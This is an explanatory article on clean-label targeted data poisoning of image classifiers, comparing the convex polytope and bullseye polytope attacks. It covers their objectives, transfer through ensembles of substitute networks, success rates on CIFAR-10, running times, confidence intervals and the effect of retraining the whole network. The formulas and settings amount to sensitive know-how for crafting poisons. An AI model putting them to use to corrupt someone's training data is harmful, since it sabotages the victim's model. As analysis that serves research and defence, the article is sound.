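| C | left + right | 1.0 | 1.55 | 1.4 | Yes |
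| D | left − right | 0 | 0.35 | 0.4 | No |

The attacker has never seen Network C, but the poisons work there, as they do in every network that adds the two pixels with positive weights. Network D measures contrast instead of brightness, and its features for the target fall just outside the convex hull of the poisons' features.

Network D also shows a drawback of using a separate coefficient for each network. Its feature is a linear combination of the other two, (B − A)/9. If one coefficient had fitted the target in both A and B, it would also have fitted the target in D and in any other network whose features are such a combination. But A needs 0.28 and B needs 0.87, so the attacker has no such guarantee. Separate coefficients make the poisons easier to find, but success in the substitute networks is then weaker evidence that the poisons will work in a new one.

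An affine map from one substitute's features to the victim's would preserve containment. Since McNeely-White and colleagues' work, researchers have tested such maps on more varied networks. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) fitted affine maps from ImageNet networks to CLIP, a family of networks trained on captioned pictures, and found that the maps worked surprisingly well. Maps in the other direction did worse, which the researchers attribute mainly to CLIP having fewer features. A substitute with few features may therefore be a poor guide to a victim with many.

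Architecture seems to matter as well. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, matched photographs of the same person across two face-recognition networks. On one set of frontal photographs, the best match was the right person less than 1% of the time before alignment and 98.5% after they rotated one feature space onto the other. For a pair with less similar architectures, the best linear map reached 84%. These figures are encouraging for an attacker, but like McNeely-White and colleagues' accuracy figures, they do not rule out a sizeable residual, and neither study used poisons.

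### What research on transfer suggests

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, put the inductive argument into mathematical form for adversarial examples. They treat the substitutes as a sample from a population of networks. An attack tuned to the sample may do worse on the population, and they prove an upper limit on how far it falls short of the best possible attack. The limit shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of networks, and it grows when the substitutes depend on one another. Going from six independent networks to 18 would cut the limit by about 40%. Three copies of ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs are far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

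In their experiments, adding networks increased success against an unseen ResNet-18. The evidence that the networks should be different from one another is more mixed. On CIFAR-10, the term for disagreement among the networks was about a hundredth the size of the term for the attack's effect on their average prediction. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) tested variety more directly by comparing four networks from one family with four from different families, and the mixed group generally transferred better. Both papers study attacks on networks that are already trained, whereas poisons must also remain effective through the victim's training.

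*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) examines poisoning starting from the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels helps the attack most. A small change tuned to a substitute network has some fraction of the effect on the victim that a change tuned to the victim would have. To a first approximation, that fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients, so it is zero when the gradients are at right angles.

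This suggests why an ensemble should help, but only up to a limit. Suppose that a tenth of each network's squared gradient norm comes from a component common to all networks, and that the rest is unrelated from one network to another. The cosine between the substitutes' average gradient and the victim's is then 0.10 with one substitute, 0.20 with six and 0.26 with 18. Adding more substitutes can never raise it above 0.32, because averaging their gradients isolates the common component but gives no information about the rest of the victim's gradient.

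In experiments by Demontis and colleagues, simpler substitutes generally worked best for adversarial examples. For poisoning, the best substitutes were usually about as complex as the victim, because their gradients aligned better with the victim's. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's complexity therefore has a reason to use several kinds of network, as Zhu and colleagues did. This support is indirect, because Demontis and colleagues made their poisons on simple two-class models, such as logistic regression, to raise the overall error rate. The poisons made up as much as 20% of the training set. They did not test a handful of correctly labelled pictures aimed at one target in a deep network.

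Later papers on targeted attacks are less favorable to ensembles. Geiping and colleagues found that ensembles brought a "modest, but stable" improvement but took a lot of computation, and left them out of their ImageNet experiments. They instead used techniques that need less computation, such as randomly shifting and flipping the poisons during crafting. However, their victims trained whole networks from scratch, which is a harder setting for the attack than a frozen feature extractor.

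*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that attacks built using substitute networks suffer a "severe performance drop". It cites the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which the attacker had only one substitute. The benchmark is good evidence against relying on a single network, but it does not test the 18-network version of the attack.

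The most direct evidence about failures comes from Aghakhani and colleagues, who examined failed attempts with their own bullseye attack. These attempts usually failed because the victim's training set contained clean pictures of the target's true class very close to the target in the victim's feature space. In most of these cases, the victim's classifier also assigned a few of the poisons to that class. Across their tests with five poisons, the victims classified only about 84% of the poisons as their assigned label.

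## What does bullseye polytope change, and why is it faster?

The convex polytope objective falls to zero as soon as the target touches the poisons' convex hull, so it does nothing to move the target further in. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the attack often leaves the target close to the hull's edge, where a small difference between the substitutes' feature spaces and the victim's can put it outside. Their attack, bullseye polytope, instead tries to place the target at the average of the poisons. It does this by fixing every mixing coefficient in advance, which also removes the slowest step of the older attack, computing those coefficients.

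### Coefficients that concentrate on a few poisons

The mixing coefficients show how close the target is to the edge of the poisons' convex hull. If one poison's coefficient is zero, the target lies on the face formed by the other poisons, and any shift away from that poison moves the target outside the hull.

Aghakhani and colleagues used the entropy of the coefficients, −Σcⱼ log₂ cⱼ, to measure how evenly they were spread. The entropy is zero when one poison has all the weight, and log₂ 5, or about 2.32, when five poisons share it equally. In the convex polytope attack, the average entropy settled at around 1.70, roughly that of three equally weighted poisons. Coefficients of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, for example, have about this entropy.

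The attack starts with equal coefficients, but they become uneven almost at once. Aghakhani (2023) explains in a doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and Security in Adversarial Settings*, that each refit favours the poisons already closest to the target. The next change to the images can reinforce the imbalance. Each network pushes poison j's features in the direction of its residual r with a strength proportional to cⱼ, so it doesn't push a poison whose coefficient is zero.

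### The bullseye objective

Bullseye polytope gives all k poisons the coefficient 1/k in every substitute network. In the notation used for the convex polytope attack, the attacker minimises

(1/2m) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(xₜ) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(xₜ)‖²

subject to ‖xⱼ − bⱼ‖∞ ≤ ε for every poison j.

The poisons' pixels are now the only unknowns. The poisons' features must average to the target's, but no single poison has to be near the target in feature space, so the requirement is still looser than feature collision's.

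The table shows the benefit for the triangle of poisons at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), comparing a target on an edge with a target at the average of the poisons. In both cases, the victim's network shifts the target by (0.2, 0.2) relative to the poisons.

| | Target on an edge | Target at the average |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the substitute network | (2, 2) | (4/3, 4/3) |
| Coefficients | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
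| Position in the victim's network | (2.2, 2.2) | (1.53, 1.53) |
| Coefficients after the shift | −0.10, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.23, 0.38, 0.38 |
| Still inside the hull? | No | Yes |

Before the shift, the convex polytope objective is zero for both targets. The bullseye objective is zero only for the second, because the first, at (2, 2), is 0.94 away from the average of the poisons. Suppose the victim's classifier scores each point as 4.2 − x − y, which labels all three poisons "dagger". After the shift, the first target is at (2.2, 2.2) and scores −0.2, so it gets its correct label, "kitchen knife". The second is at (1.53, 1.53) and scores about 1.1, so it is labeled "dagger".

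Equal coefficients make the smallest coefficient as large as possible, so each one can fall by 1/k before the target leaves the hull. But the average isn't necessarily the point furthest from the edges. In this triangle, the average is 0.94 from the nearest edge, while the point (1.17, 1.17) is 1.17 from all three.

Equal coefficients also limit the damage to the attack when the victim's classifier assigns some of the poisons to the target's true class. Suppose two of five poisons fail in this way and score −1, while the other three score 1. With equal coefficients, the target scores 0.2 whichever two fail. With coefficients of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, it scores −0.6 if the two heaviest poisons fail and 0.8 if they succeed along with one of the 0.1s. The average score over all possible pairs of failures is the same, but the uneven attack depends heavily on two poisons.

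In a real feature space with 2,048 dimensions, the hull of five poisons spans at most four dimensions, so centring the target only protects it against shifts within those four. Even weights still help in the other directions because unrelated errors in the poisons' positions cancel more when averaged. The remaining error is 45% of a single error's length, compared with 58% for the uneven weights above.

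### What the attacker gives up

Every exact solution to the bullseye problem also solves the convex polytope problem, but the reverse isn't true. A perfect optimiser could therefore always get the convex polytope objective at least as low as the bullseye objective. With five poisons and 18 networks, the attacker loses 72 free coefficients and keeps 15,360 colour values. Losing even those few coefficients can matter a lot when the limit on pixel changes is tight.

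In the two-pixel example, the poisons (0.5, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.6) surround the target (0.9, 0.5) in networks A and B, but with different coefficients in each. Bullseye polytope needs the poisons' features to average to the target's in both networks, which happens only if the pictures themselves average to (0.9, 0.5). If the first poison's base image is (0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.1, its left pixel can't go above 0.6. The second poison's left pixel would then have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible because the maximum brightness is 1.

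With brighter base images, the attacker could use (0.82, 0.4) and (0.98, 0.6), which average to the target. These poisons also work in network D, which computes left − right, where the convex polytope poisons failed. Their features there are 0.42 and 0.38, and the target's is 0.40. This advantage comes from sharing coefficients across networks, not from centring, because coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 in both networks would also provide it.

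### A matching average does not ensure a wide hull

Poisons at (1.3, 1.3), (1.4, 1.3) and (1.3, 1.4) have the same average as the corners of the large triangle, so they also bring the bullseye objective to zero for a target at (4/3, 4/3). But the shift of (0.2, 0.2) moves the target well outside this small triangle. In the extreme case, all the poisons coincide with the target and the hull shrinks to a point, but the objective is still zero.

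The objective doesn't reward spreading the poisons out in feature space, but it doesn't pull them together either. In each network, it pushes every poison's features in the same direction with the same strength. If the features moved exactly that way, the distances between the poisons would stay the same, but real networks are nonlinear, so the features won't all move identically. The limit on pixel changes probably helps keep the poisons apart, because each one has to stay close to its own base image.

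Aghakhani and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using the average. Victims normally shuffle their training data, so the trained model's prediction should not depend on the order of the poisons. A result called Deep Sets shows that one can write such a function in terms of the average of some feature map over the set. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not a formal theorem, because this map may not be the feature extractor used in the attack.

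The two triangles show why the gap matters. Suppose the only clean picture is a kitchen knife at (2.2, 2.2), the target is at (1.9, 1.9) in the victim's feature space, and the victim trains a maximum-margin classifier. With the large triangle of poisons, the boundary runs through (2.1, 2.1) and the classifier labels the target "dagger". With the small triangle, the boundary runs through about (1.78, 1.78) and the classifier labels the target correctly. The average of the poisons' features is the same in both cases, so the average alone can't determine the result.

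### Is centring responsible for the improvement?

Bullseye polytope generally succeeds more often than convex polytope, but that alone doesn't show that centring is the reason. In their conference slides, Aghakhani and colleagues raise the possibility that a simpler algorithm just optimises the images better. To check, they ran the attack with other sets of fixed coefficients, which removed the fitting step without putting the target at the average. Sets with higher entropy generally did better, especially against architectures not among the substitutes. The values of the coefficients therefore matter, not only whether they are fixed.

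Entropy is only a rough measure of distance from the edge, however. Coefficients of 0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 1.12 and put the target inside the hull, while coefficients of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 have a higher entropy, 1.72, but put it on the edge. The experiment is good evidence that even weights help, but it can't separate the effect of distance from the edge from other benefits, such as errors cancelling.

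### Averaging over several dropout draws

Fixed coefficients make dropout harder to handle. When dropout changes the poisons' feature vectors, convex polytope can refit its coefficients to partly offset the change. Aghakhani and colleagues found that without this adjustment, bullseye polytope's objective fluctuated much more from step to step, which made it harder for the optimiser to converge.

Bullseye polytope's remedy is to pass the poisons through each network R times per step, with different units switched off each time, and use the average of the resulting features. BP-3x and BP-5x are the versions with three and five passes. When the victim retrained the whole network, three passes raised the attack's success rate by 8.5 percentage points over one pass.

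More draws are not purely an advantage. Let r̄ be the average residual over all possible dropout draws in one network, and V the average squared distance of a single draw's residual from r̄. If the draws are independent, the expected squared length of the averaged residual is

‖r̄‖² + V/R.

With one draw, the objective counts V in full, so it favours poisons whose mixture hardly changes when dropout turns units off. That stability is a large part of the reason for using dropout. With five draws, the optimiser gets a steadier signal, but V counts for only a fifth as much. This may be one reason why the gains shrink as draws are added. With a frozen feature extractor, going from three draws to five raised the average success rate over the course of the attack by less than one percentage point.

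### Running times

The coefficient step took most of the running time, although Zhu and colleagues had expected it to take much less computation than updating the images, because each network has only about five coefficients. With 18 networks and 4,000 iterations, the program fits 72,000 sets of coefficients, at about 0.75 seconds each.

Bullseye polytope skips all these fits. Aghakhani and colleagues timed both attacks on Nvidia Titan RTX graphics cards, and the table gives the average time in minutes to make one set of poisons.

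| Setting | Convex polytope | Bullseye, one draw | Bullseye, three draws | Bullseye, five draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen feature extractor, 18 substitutes, 5 poisons, 4,000 iterations | 1,002 | 47 | 88 | 141 |
| Whole network retrained, 12 substitutes, 5 poisons, 1,500 iterations | 1,180 | 15 | 98 | not reported |
| Frozen feature extractor, 10 poisons, 800 iterations | 603 | 7 | not reported | not reported |

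The paper's headline twelvefold speed-up is for bullseye polytope with three draws when the victim retrains the whole network, where it takes 98 minutes and convex polytope takes 1,180. With a frozen feature extractor, bullseye polytope is about 21 times faster with one draw, 11 times faster with three and 7 times faster with five. Against some victims it also needs fewer iterations to reach the same success rate, so it can save even more time in practice.

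The 15-minute figure is doubtful. Aghakhani and colleagues describe convex polytope as 36 times slower in that setting, but 1,180 divided by 15 is about 79. A factor of 36 would mean bullseye polytope took about 33 minutes. That would also fit the 98 minutes for three draws, since tripling the draws should at most roughly triple the time. The twelvefold figure doesn't depend on which number is right.

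Bullseye polytope's speed advantage grows with the number of poisons. When the number rose from five to ten, convex polytope's time per iteration increased from about 15 seconds to 45, while bullseye polytope's stayed below one second. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the increase to solving ten coefficient problems instead of five. However, their algorithm listing has one problem per network, so adding poisons makes each problem larger but doesn't change the number of problems. They also report a 59-fold speed advantage when the attacker uses five photographs of the same object as targets.

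Bullseye polytope is faster because it fixes the coefficients, which removes the step of fitting them. Any fixed coefficients would do this, including ones that put the target near an edge. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, correctly says that centring the target and the improved efficiency arrived together, but it credits the efficiency to the centring.

The size of the speed-up also depends on how well the older attack was programmed. A check for improvement slows its fitting step. The algorithm in Zhu and colleagues' paper doesn't include this check, but Aghakhani and colleagues used the program that Zhu's group released. If a better solver took a millisecond per fit, all 72,000 fits would take just over a minute. Bullseye polytope would then probably lose most of its speed advantage with a frozen feature extractor, but it would still be more robust.

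For an attacker with a single target, 17 hours on one graphics card is not much of an obstacle, but researchers test many targets. On one card, convex polytope would take about 35 days for 50 targets, and bullseye polytope with three draws would take about three days. Faster attacks also make it easier to test defences. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested a method of cleaning training data and chose bullseye polytope as one of three attacks without triggers. Their experiments used 500 poisons at a time.

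## How often do the attacks work when the feature extractor is frozen?

With a frozen feature extractor, the polytope attacks succeed in about 40% of trials if the attacker has the images used to train the victim's extractor, and in 20–25% if the attacker has none of them. These rates are for five poisoned images in a training set of 500. Bullseye polytope does slightly better than convex polytope, but most of the evidence comes from 50 target images and one pair of classes.

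Aghakhani and colleagues ran both attacks with the settings that Zhu and colleagues used for convex polytope in 2019.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
| Pretraining pictures | 48,000 (4,800 per class) |
| Fine-tuning pictures | 500 (50 per class) |
| Substitute networks | 18: SENet-18, ResNet-50, ResNeXt-29, DPN-92, MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet, at three dropout rates each |
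| Victims with a known architecture | The same six architectures, with different weights |
| Victims with an unseen architecture | ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
| Poisons | 5 pictures of ships, ε = 0.1 |
| Targets | 50 pictures of frogs, which the attacker wants labelled "ship" |

Each set of poisons goes into the training data of all eight victims, so a success rate usually covers 400 trials. The pretraining and fine-tuning sets share no pictures but contain the same ten classes. The victim's extractor has therefore already learned to separate frogs from ships, whereas the marketplace employee's network may never have learned to separate daggers from kitchen knives.

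The poisons replaced five clean ships in the fine-tuning set. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) instead took its base images from the 1,500 pictures left over after the split. Xu and colleagues point out that an attack is easier when poisons replace clean pictures than when they are added to an intact set. The effect is probably small here, because the main obstacle to the attack is the clean frogs near the target, which all stay in the set.

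### Success rates

The table gives success rates averaged over the eight victims. The rates for an attacker who has the pretraining photographs come from attacks stopped after 800 iterations, a fifth of the usual number.

| Attack | Five poisons | Ten poisons | Five poisons, no pretraining photographs in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope | 37.25% | 51.25% | 20–25% |
| Bullseye polytope, one dropout draw | 42.5% | 57.75% | 20–25% |

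Bullseye polytope with three dropout draws succeeded 47.25% of the time when it used five poisons. Feature collision did worse than either polytope attack. Aghakhani and colleagues report that its success rate was on average about 20 percentage points lower than convex polytope's in the 2019 experiments.

The attack is much easier when the attacker has the victim's feature extractor. Shafahi and colleagues used feature collision with one poison per target and succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried.

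Knowing the architecture but not the weights may help much less. Aghakhani and colleagues plot each victim's results but give only the averages as numbers, so the table combines known and unseen architectures. In a later standardised test with a single substitute network, bullseye polytope succeeded in 10% of trials against the same architecture with different weights and in 6–9% against four unseen architectures.

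For a frozen extractor, the abstract of Aghakhani and colleagues' paper reports that bullseye polytope with three draws beats convex polytope by 7.44 percentage points. This figure is the average lead over all 4,000 iterations and does not come from the rates in the table. The average also depends on how early each attack produces good poisons. Bullseye polytope converges faster, so an attacker who lets both attacks finish may see a different gap.

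Zhu and colleagues' headline result was a success rate of over 50% with 1% of the training data poisoned. The 1% is five poisons among the 500 fine-tuning pictures, or about 0.01% of all the pictures the victim's network learned from, including those used in pretraining. The attacker almost certainly had the victim's pretraining pictures, since convex polytope reached only 20–25% without them. The 37.25% in the table doesn't contradict the result of over 50%, because that attack stopped early.

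To test an attacker who lacks the victims' pretraining images, Aghakhani and colleagues trained the victims on the first 2,400 images of each class and the substitutes on the next 2,400. In another version, where the two sets shared half their images, bullseye polytope with five draws beat convex polytope by 9.27 points on average over the run. With no shared images, both attacks did much worse and the lead almost disappeared, possibly because the substitutes' errors were too large in the many directions where centring gives no protection.

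Some of the drop from the main experiment could be due to pretraining every network on half as many pictures. The size of the pretraining sets can't explain the difference between sharing half the pictures and sharing none, since it was the same in both cases. Even when no pictures were shared, the attacker's came from the same collection as the victim's and showed the same ten classes, which many real attackers couldn't count on.

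### More poisons, larger changes and more networks

Adding poisons raises the success rate considerably. These results are for bullseye polytope with one draw.

| Poisons | Success rate | Poisons that the victim labels "ship" | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.0% | 82.3% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| 7 | 49.5% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 57.75% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

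With 25 poisons the rate was 75%, but by then half of the victim's 50 ships were poisons.

Extra poisons seem to help during the victim's training, when a larger group is more likely to outweigh the clean frogs close to the target. The table fits this explanation, since victims gave more of the poisons their assigned label as the number grew. The benefit doesn't seem to come from a closer match to the target's features, because Aghakhani and colleagues found that extra poisons hardly improved the bullseye objective.

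Loosening the limit on pixel changes (ε) made bullseye polytope more successful up to about 0.05, with little gain beyond that. The attack succeeded in 4.5% of trials at ε = 0.01, 33% at 0.03 and about 40% at 0.05, and its success rate stayed between 39.75% and 43.25% from 0.1 to 0.3. At ε = 0.01, victim models classified 96% of the poisons as ships, more than at any other limit, but the attack nearly always failed. These poisons barely differ from ordinary ships, so they are easy to classify correctly but too far from the frog in feature space to affect its label.

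The original limit of 0.1 is therefore higher than the attack needs. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves noticeable noise in the pictures. At 0.03, or about 8 steps out of 255, the noise is much weaker and the success rate falls by less than ten percentage points.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much it helps to use several substitute networks instead of one. Their fine-tuning set had 2,500 pictures, and they limited pixel changes to 8 steps for every attack. The table shows success rates against architectures other than the one used in the single-network attack.

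| Attack | 50 poisons, one substitute | 50 poisons, several substitutes | 250 poisons, one substitute | 250 poisons, several substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 7% | 19.5% | 17% | 69% |
| Convex polytope | 8% | 22% | 5% | 37% |

Using several networks helped both attacks a lot, but it slightly lowered convex polytope's success against the network the attacker already had, for example from 24% to 22% with 50 poisons. This was presumably because the poisons no longer fitted that network as closely.

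With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded far more often than convex polytope, the reverse of the 2019 ranking. But the fine-tuning set had only 250 pictures per class, so an attacker with 250 poisons from one class would control every picture in that class, which makes the result a poor guide to attacks with five poisons. With 50 poisons, the two attacks' success rates were within three points, so convex polytope's advantage over feature collision may depend on having very few poisons, or on the unequal pixel limits in the 2019 comparison.

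Zhu and colleagues report that dropout also made their poisons transfer better. For bullseye polytope, averaging three dropout draws instead of one raised the success rate by 4.75 percentage points after 800 iterations.

Going from three poisons to ten lowered the victim's ordinary accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, or 32 pictures in a test set of 10,000, which would be too small a drop to reveal the attack.

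### How precise are rates based on 50 targets?

A common way to express the uncertainty in a success rate p from n trials is to add and subtract 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which should give a 95% confidence interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are unreliable for small samples. In their simulations with 100 observations, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives that include the Wilson interval, which *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) writes out in a form equivalent to

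[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

Bullseye polytope succeeded in 170 of 400 trials, or 42.5%. With p = 0.425 and n = 400, the formula gives 0.426 ± 0.048, an interval from 38% to 47%.

That interval is too narrow, because the 400 trials are not independent. All eight victims train on the same poisons for a given target frog, so the attack tends to succeed or fail on several of them together. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in language tests that ask several questions about one passage. If ρ is the average correlation between two victims' results on the same target, the 400 trials are equivalent to roughly 400/(1 + 7ρ) independent ones.

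| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval for a rate of 42.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 38–47% |
| 0.5 | 89 | 33–53% |
| 1 | 50 | 30–56% |

The correlation is probably substantial. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested bullseye polytope with three draws on only the first five frogs, it succeeded in 35 of 40 trials (87.5%). Over all 50 frogs, the rate was 47.25%. If the trials had been independent, each with a 47% chance of success, 35 or more successes in 40 would have been extremely unlikely.

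Other experiments also found large differences between targets. Zhu and colleagues describe a noisy picture of a frog that both feature collision and convex polytope attacked successfully. They suggest that it was easier to attack because it was unusual for its class. To test this idea, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and ranked test pictures by how reliably the networks classified them during training. They then attacked pictures from both ends of the ranking, using a frozen extractor that the attacker knew. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 94.7% of the least reliably classified pictures and 49.8% of the most reliably classified. For feature collision, the rates were 28.4% and 1.2%.

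An average over 50 frogs therefore depends on how many of them are easy. It is even less informative about one particular target, such as the seller's knife photograph. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report success on the hardest targets instead of relying on averages over random ones.

The interval also leaves out variation between victim networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that the 2019 experiments used the same pretrained networks in every trial, so testing more targets would improve the estimate for those eight networks but not for others.

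Comparing the two polytope attacks is easier than estimating either one's success rate, because both faced the same targets and victims. With five poisons, bullseye polytope succeeded 170 times and convex polytope 149 times. The difference of 21 is strong evidence for bullseye polytope if convex polytope almost never succeeded where bullseye polytope failed, but it could easily be chance if each attack often succeeded where the other failed. The totals don't show which was the case. Bullseye polytope also had more successes with ten poisons, 231 to 205, but this is only partly independent support if both comparisons used the same 50 frogs.

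### What can one pair of classes show?

Zhu and colleagues chose the frog and ship classes at random, and Aghakhani and colleagues kept that pair for their main experiments. Testing one pair is enough to show that an attack is possible and to compare two attacks under equal conditions, but not to show how success varies between classes.

Aghakhani and colleagues also tried all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, using bullseye polytope with three draws and five targets per pair. The average success rate was 40.83%, not far below the 47.25% for frogs and ships. Success varied widely with the class that the attacker wanted the victim to choose. Attacks aimed at the label "airplane" succeeded in 16% of trials and those aimed at "deer" in 24%, compared with 57% for "cat" and 58% for "truck". The target's true class mattered less, with rates from 33% for cats to 44% for deer.

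Reversing a pair of classes can also change the result. The attack made victims label frogs as ships in 35 of 40 trials, but never ships as frogs. Each figure comes from only five targets, and the 35 successes came from the five frogs that were much easier than the rest.

The low rate for "airplane" may be partly due to the choice of base images. In the main experiment, the researchers made the poisons from the first five ships in the fine-tuning set. If they chose base images for the other classes in the same way, every attack aimed at "airplane" altered the same five airplane pictures, and others might have worked better.

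Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the original class pairs with random ones, this time against a network that the attacker knew. Convex polytope succeeded in 83% of 100 trials with frogs and ships and in 88% with random pairs. This difference is about one standard error, so it could be chance, and it is weak support for their conclusion that success depends heavily on the pair. Their evidence is stronger for feature collision, which succeeded in 80% of trials with its original pair and 92% with random ones, a difference of about two and a half standard errors.

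## What happens when the victim retrains the whole network?

Both attacks become harder when the victim updates every layer, because training changes the feature space in which the attacker placed the poisons. In Zhu and colleagues' 2019 experiments, poisons that surrounded the target only in the final feature space almost never worked in this setting. The attack worked more often when the poisons surrounded the target at several depths of the network at once, and bullseye polytope later raised the success rate considerably.

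### How retraining separates the poisons from the target

Let Δ(x) be the change that training makes to the features of image x. If the mixture of poisons missed the target by a residual r before training, it misses afterwards by

r + Δ(xₜ) − Σcⱼ Δ(xⱼ).

The drift doesn't harm the attack if the target moves exactly as the mixture of poisons does. However, the training set includes the poisons but not the target, so the target and the mixture need not move together.

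Suppose the pretrained network computes a single feature, left + 10 × right, from a two-pixel image. The poisons are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.58), the target is a kitchen knife at (0.9, 0.5), and the only clean picture is another knife at (0.9, 0.6). Knives have brighter left pixels than daggers, so retraining increases the weight on the left pixel. The victim places the boundary halfway between the clean knife and the nearest poison.

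| Weight on left pixel | Poisons | Target | Boundary | Target between the poisons? | Target's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pretrained) | 5.5 and 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 | Yes | Dagger |
| 1.5 | 5.75 and 6.55 | 6.35 | 6.95 | Yes | Dagger |
| 3 | 6.5 and 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | No | Dagger |
| 6 | 8.0 and 8.8 | 10.4 | 10.1 | No | Kitchen knife |

When the victim retrains the whole network, the attack loses its guarantee well before it fails. It eventually fails because the target and the average poison differ by (0.4, −0.04) in pixels. The pretrained feature happened to cancel out this difference, but retraining makes the network sensitive to it.

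The same thing happens in the simplified model that Kumar and colleagues analysed, in which the feature extractor is a matrix B, the final layer is a vector v and the loss is the squared error. Let eᵢ be the label of training image xᵢ minus the network's output for it. One small training step of size η changes the features of an image x by

2ηv Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·x).

Features therefore change only for images that overlap with the training data. The pixel difference between the target and the mixture is δ = xₜ − Σcⱼxⱼ. An exact mixture has Bδ = 0, but after one step the residual is 2ηv Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·δ).

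This residual points along v, the only direction the final layer responds to, so all of it affects the score. Its sign is also usually bad for the attacker, because the difference δ looks like a kitchen knife minus some daggers. Clean knives tend to overlap with δ positively and clean daggers negatively, and both push the target's score towards "kitchen knife". Real extractors are not linear, but this suggests that clean pictures work against the attack once the victim lets them change the features.

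Kumar and colleagues found that the features of pictures resembling the training data moved only about 13% more than those of unfamiliar pictures in a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to recognise 17 kinds of animal. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) repeated the comparison with CLIP models in *Lipsum-FT* and found no such pattern. In one of their two test collections, the features of unfamiliar pictures moved more. Neither study included poisons, which are both training pictures and unusual ones, so it is hard to predict whether their features move more or less than the target's.

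### Matching the target at several depths

Zhu and colleagues responded by cutting each substitute network into blocks and applying the convex polytope objective to the output of every block. Let fᵢˡ(x) be the output of network i after its first l blocks. The attacker minimises

(1/2m) Σₗ Σᵢ ‖fᵢˡ(xₜ) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼˡ fᵢˡ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢˡ(xₜ)‖²

under the same constraints as the single-layer version. Each block of each network has its own set of coefficients cᵢⱼˡ, which the bullseye version replaces with 1/k.

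Zhu and colleagues reasoned that because the poisons all come from one class, a network retrained in every layer can learn to separate them from the target. A network cut off after its early blocks is worse at this, so poisons that also work on these shorter networks are more likely to survive retraining. The shorter networks also add variety to the attacker's set of substitute networks.

There is a second reason, which depends on where the drift occurs. If the early blocks barely change, a mixture that matches the target there still matches it after training, and the later blocks receive nearly the inputs that the attacker planned for. Several studies of ordinary fine-tuning support this, with exceptions:

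- Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on further CIFAR-10 pictures. Its early layers hardly changed. They changed more when the new pictures showed house numbers, and more still when the labels were random.
- Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, found that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on medical images changed mainly its final layers, but that the pattern differed between architectures.
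- Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, measured how widely a CLIP model spreads its attention across a picture. After aggressive fine-tuning on photographs of pets, the largest changes were in the later layers.

The polytope experiments used CIFAR-10 for both pretraining and fine-tuning, the setting where Goerttler and Obermayer saw the early layers drift least. A marketplace employee who retrains a general-purpose network on knives and daggers would probably change those layers more, so the CIFAR-10 success rates may overstate how well the attacks would work against that victim.

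### Where the linear proof stops

A target inside the poisons' convex hull at one block need not be inside it at the next. Suppose one block outputs a single number z, with the poisons at −1 and 1 and the target at 0. The next block has two ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) and max(0, −z). The poisons are now at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the target is at (0, 0). A final layer that scores each point (x, y) as x + y − 0.5 gives both poisons 0.5 and the target −0.5, so the target keeps its correct label even though it was inside the hull one block earlier.

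If the poisons had been at 1 and 3 and the target at 2, all three would have been on the same side of the kink. The block would then have acted on them as a linear map and kept the target in the middle. Containment passes through later layers to the extent that those layers are close to linear across the region the poisons span. For smooth layers whose second derivative is at most M, an exact mixture at one depth misses the target further up by at most

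(M/2) Σcⱼ‖pⱼ − t‖²,

where pⱼ and t are the features at the earlier depth. Halving the distances between the poisons and the target cuts this limit to a quarter.

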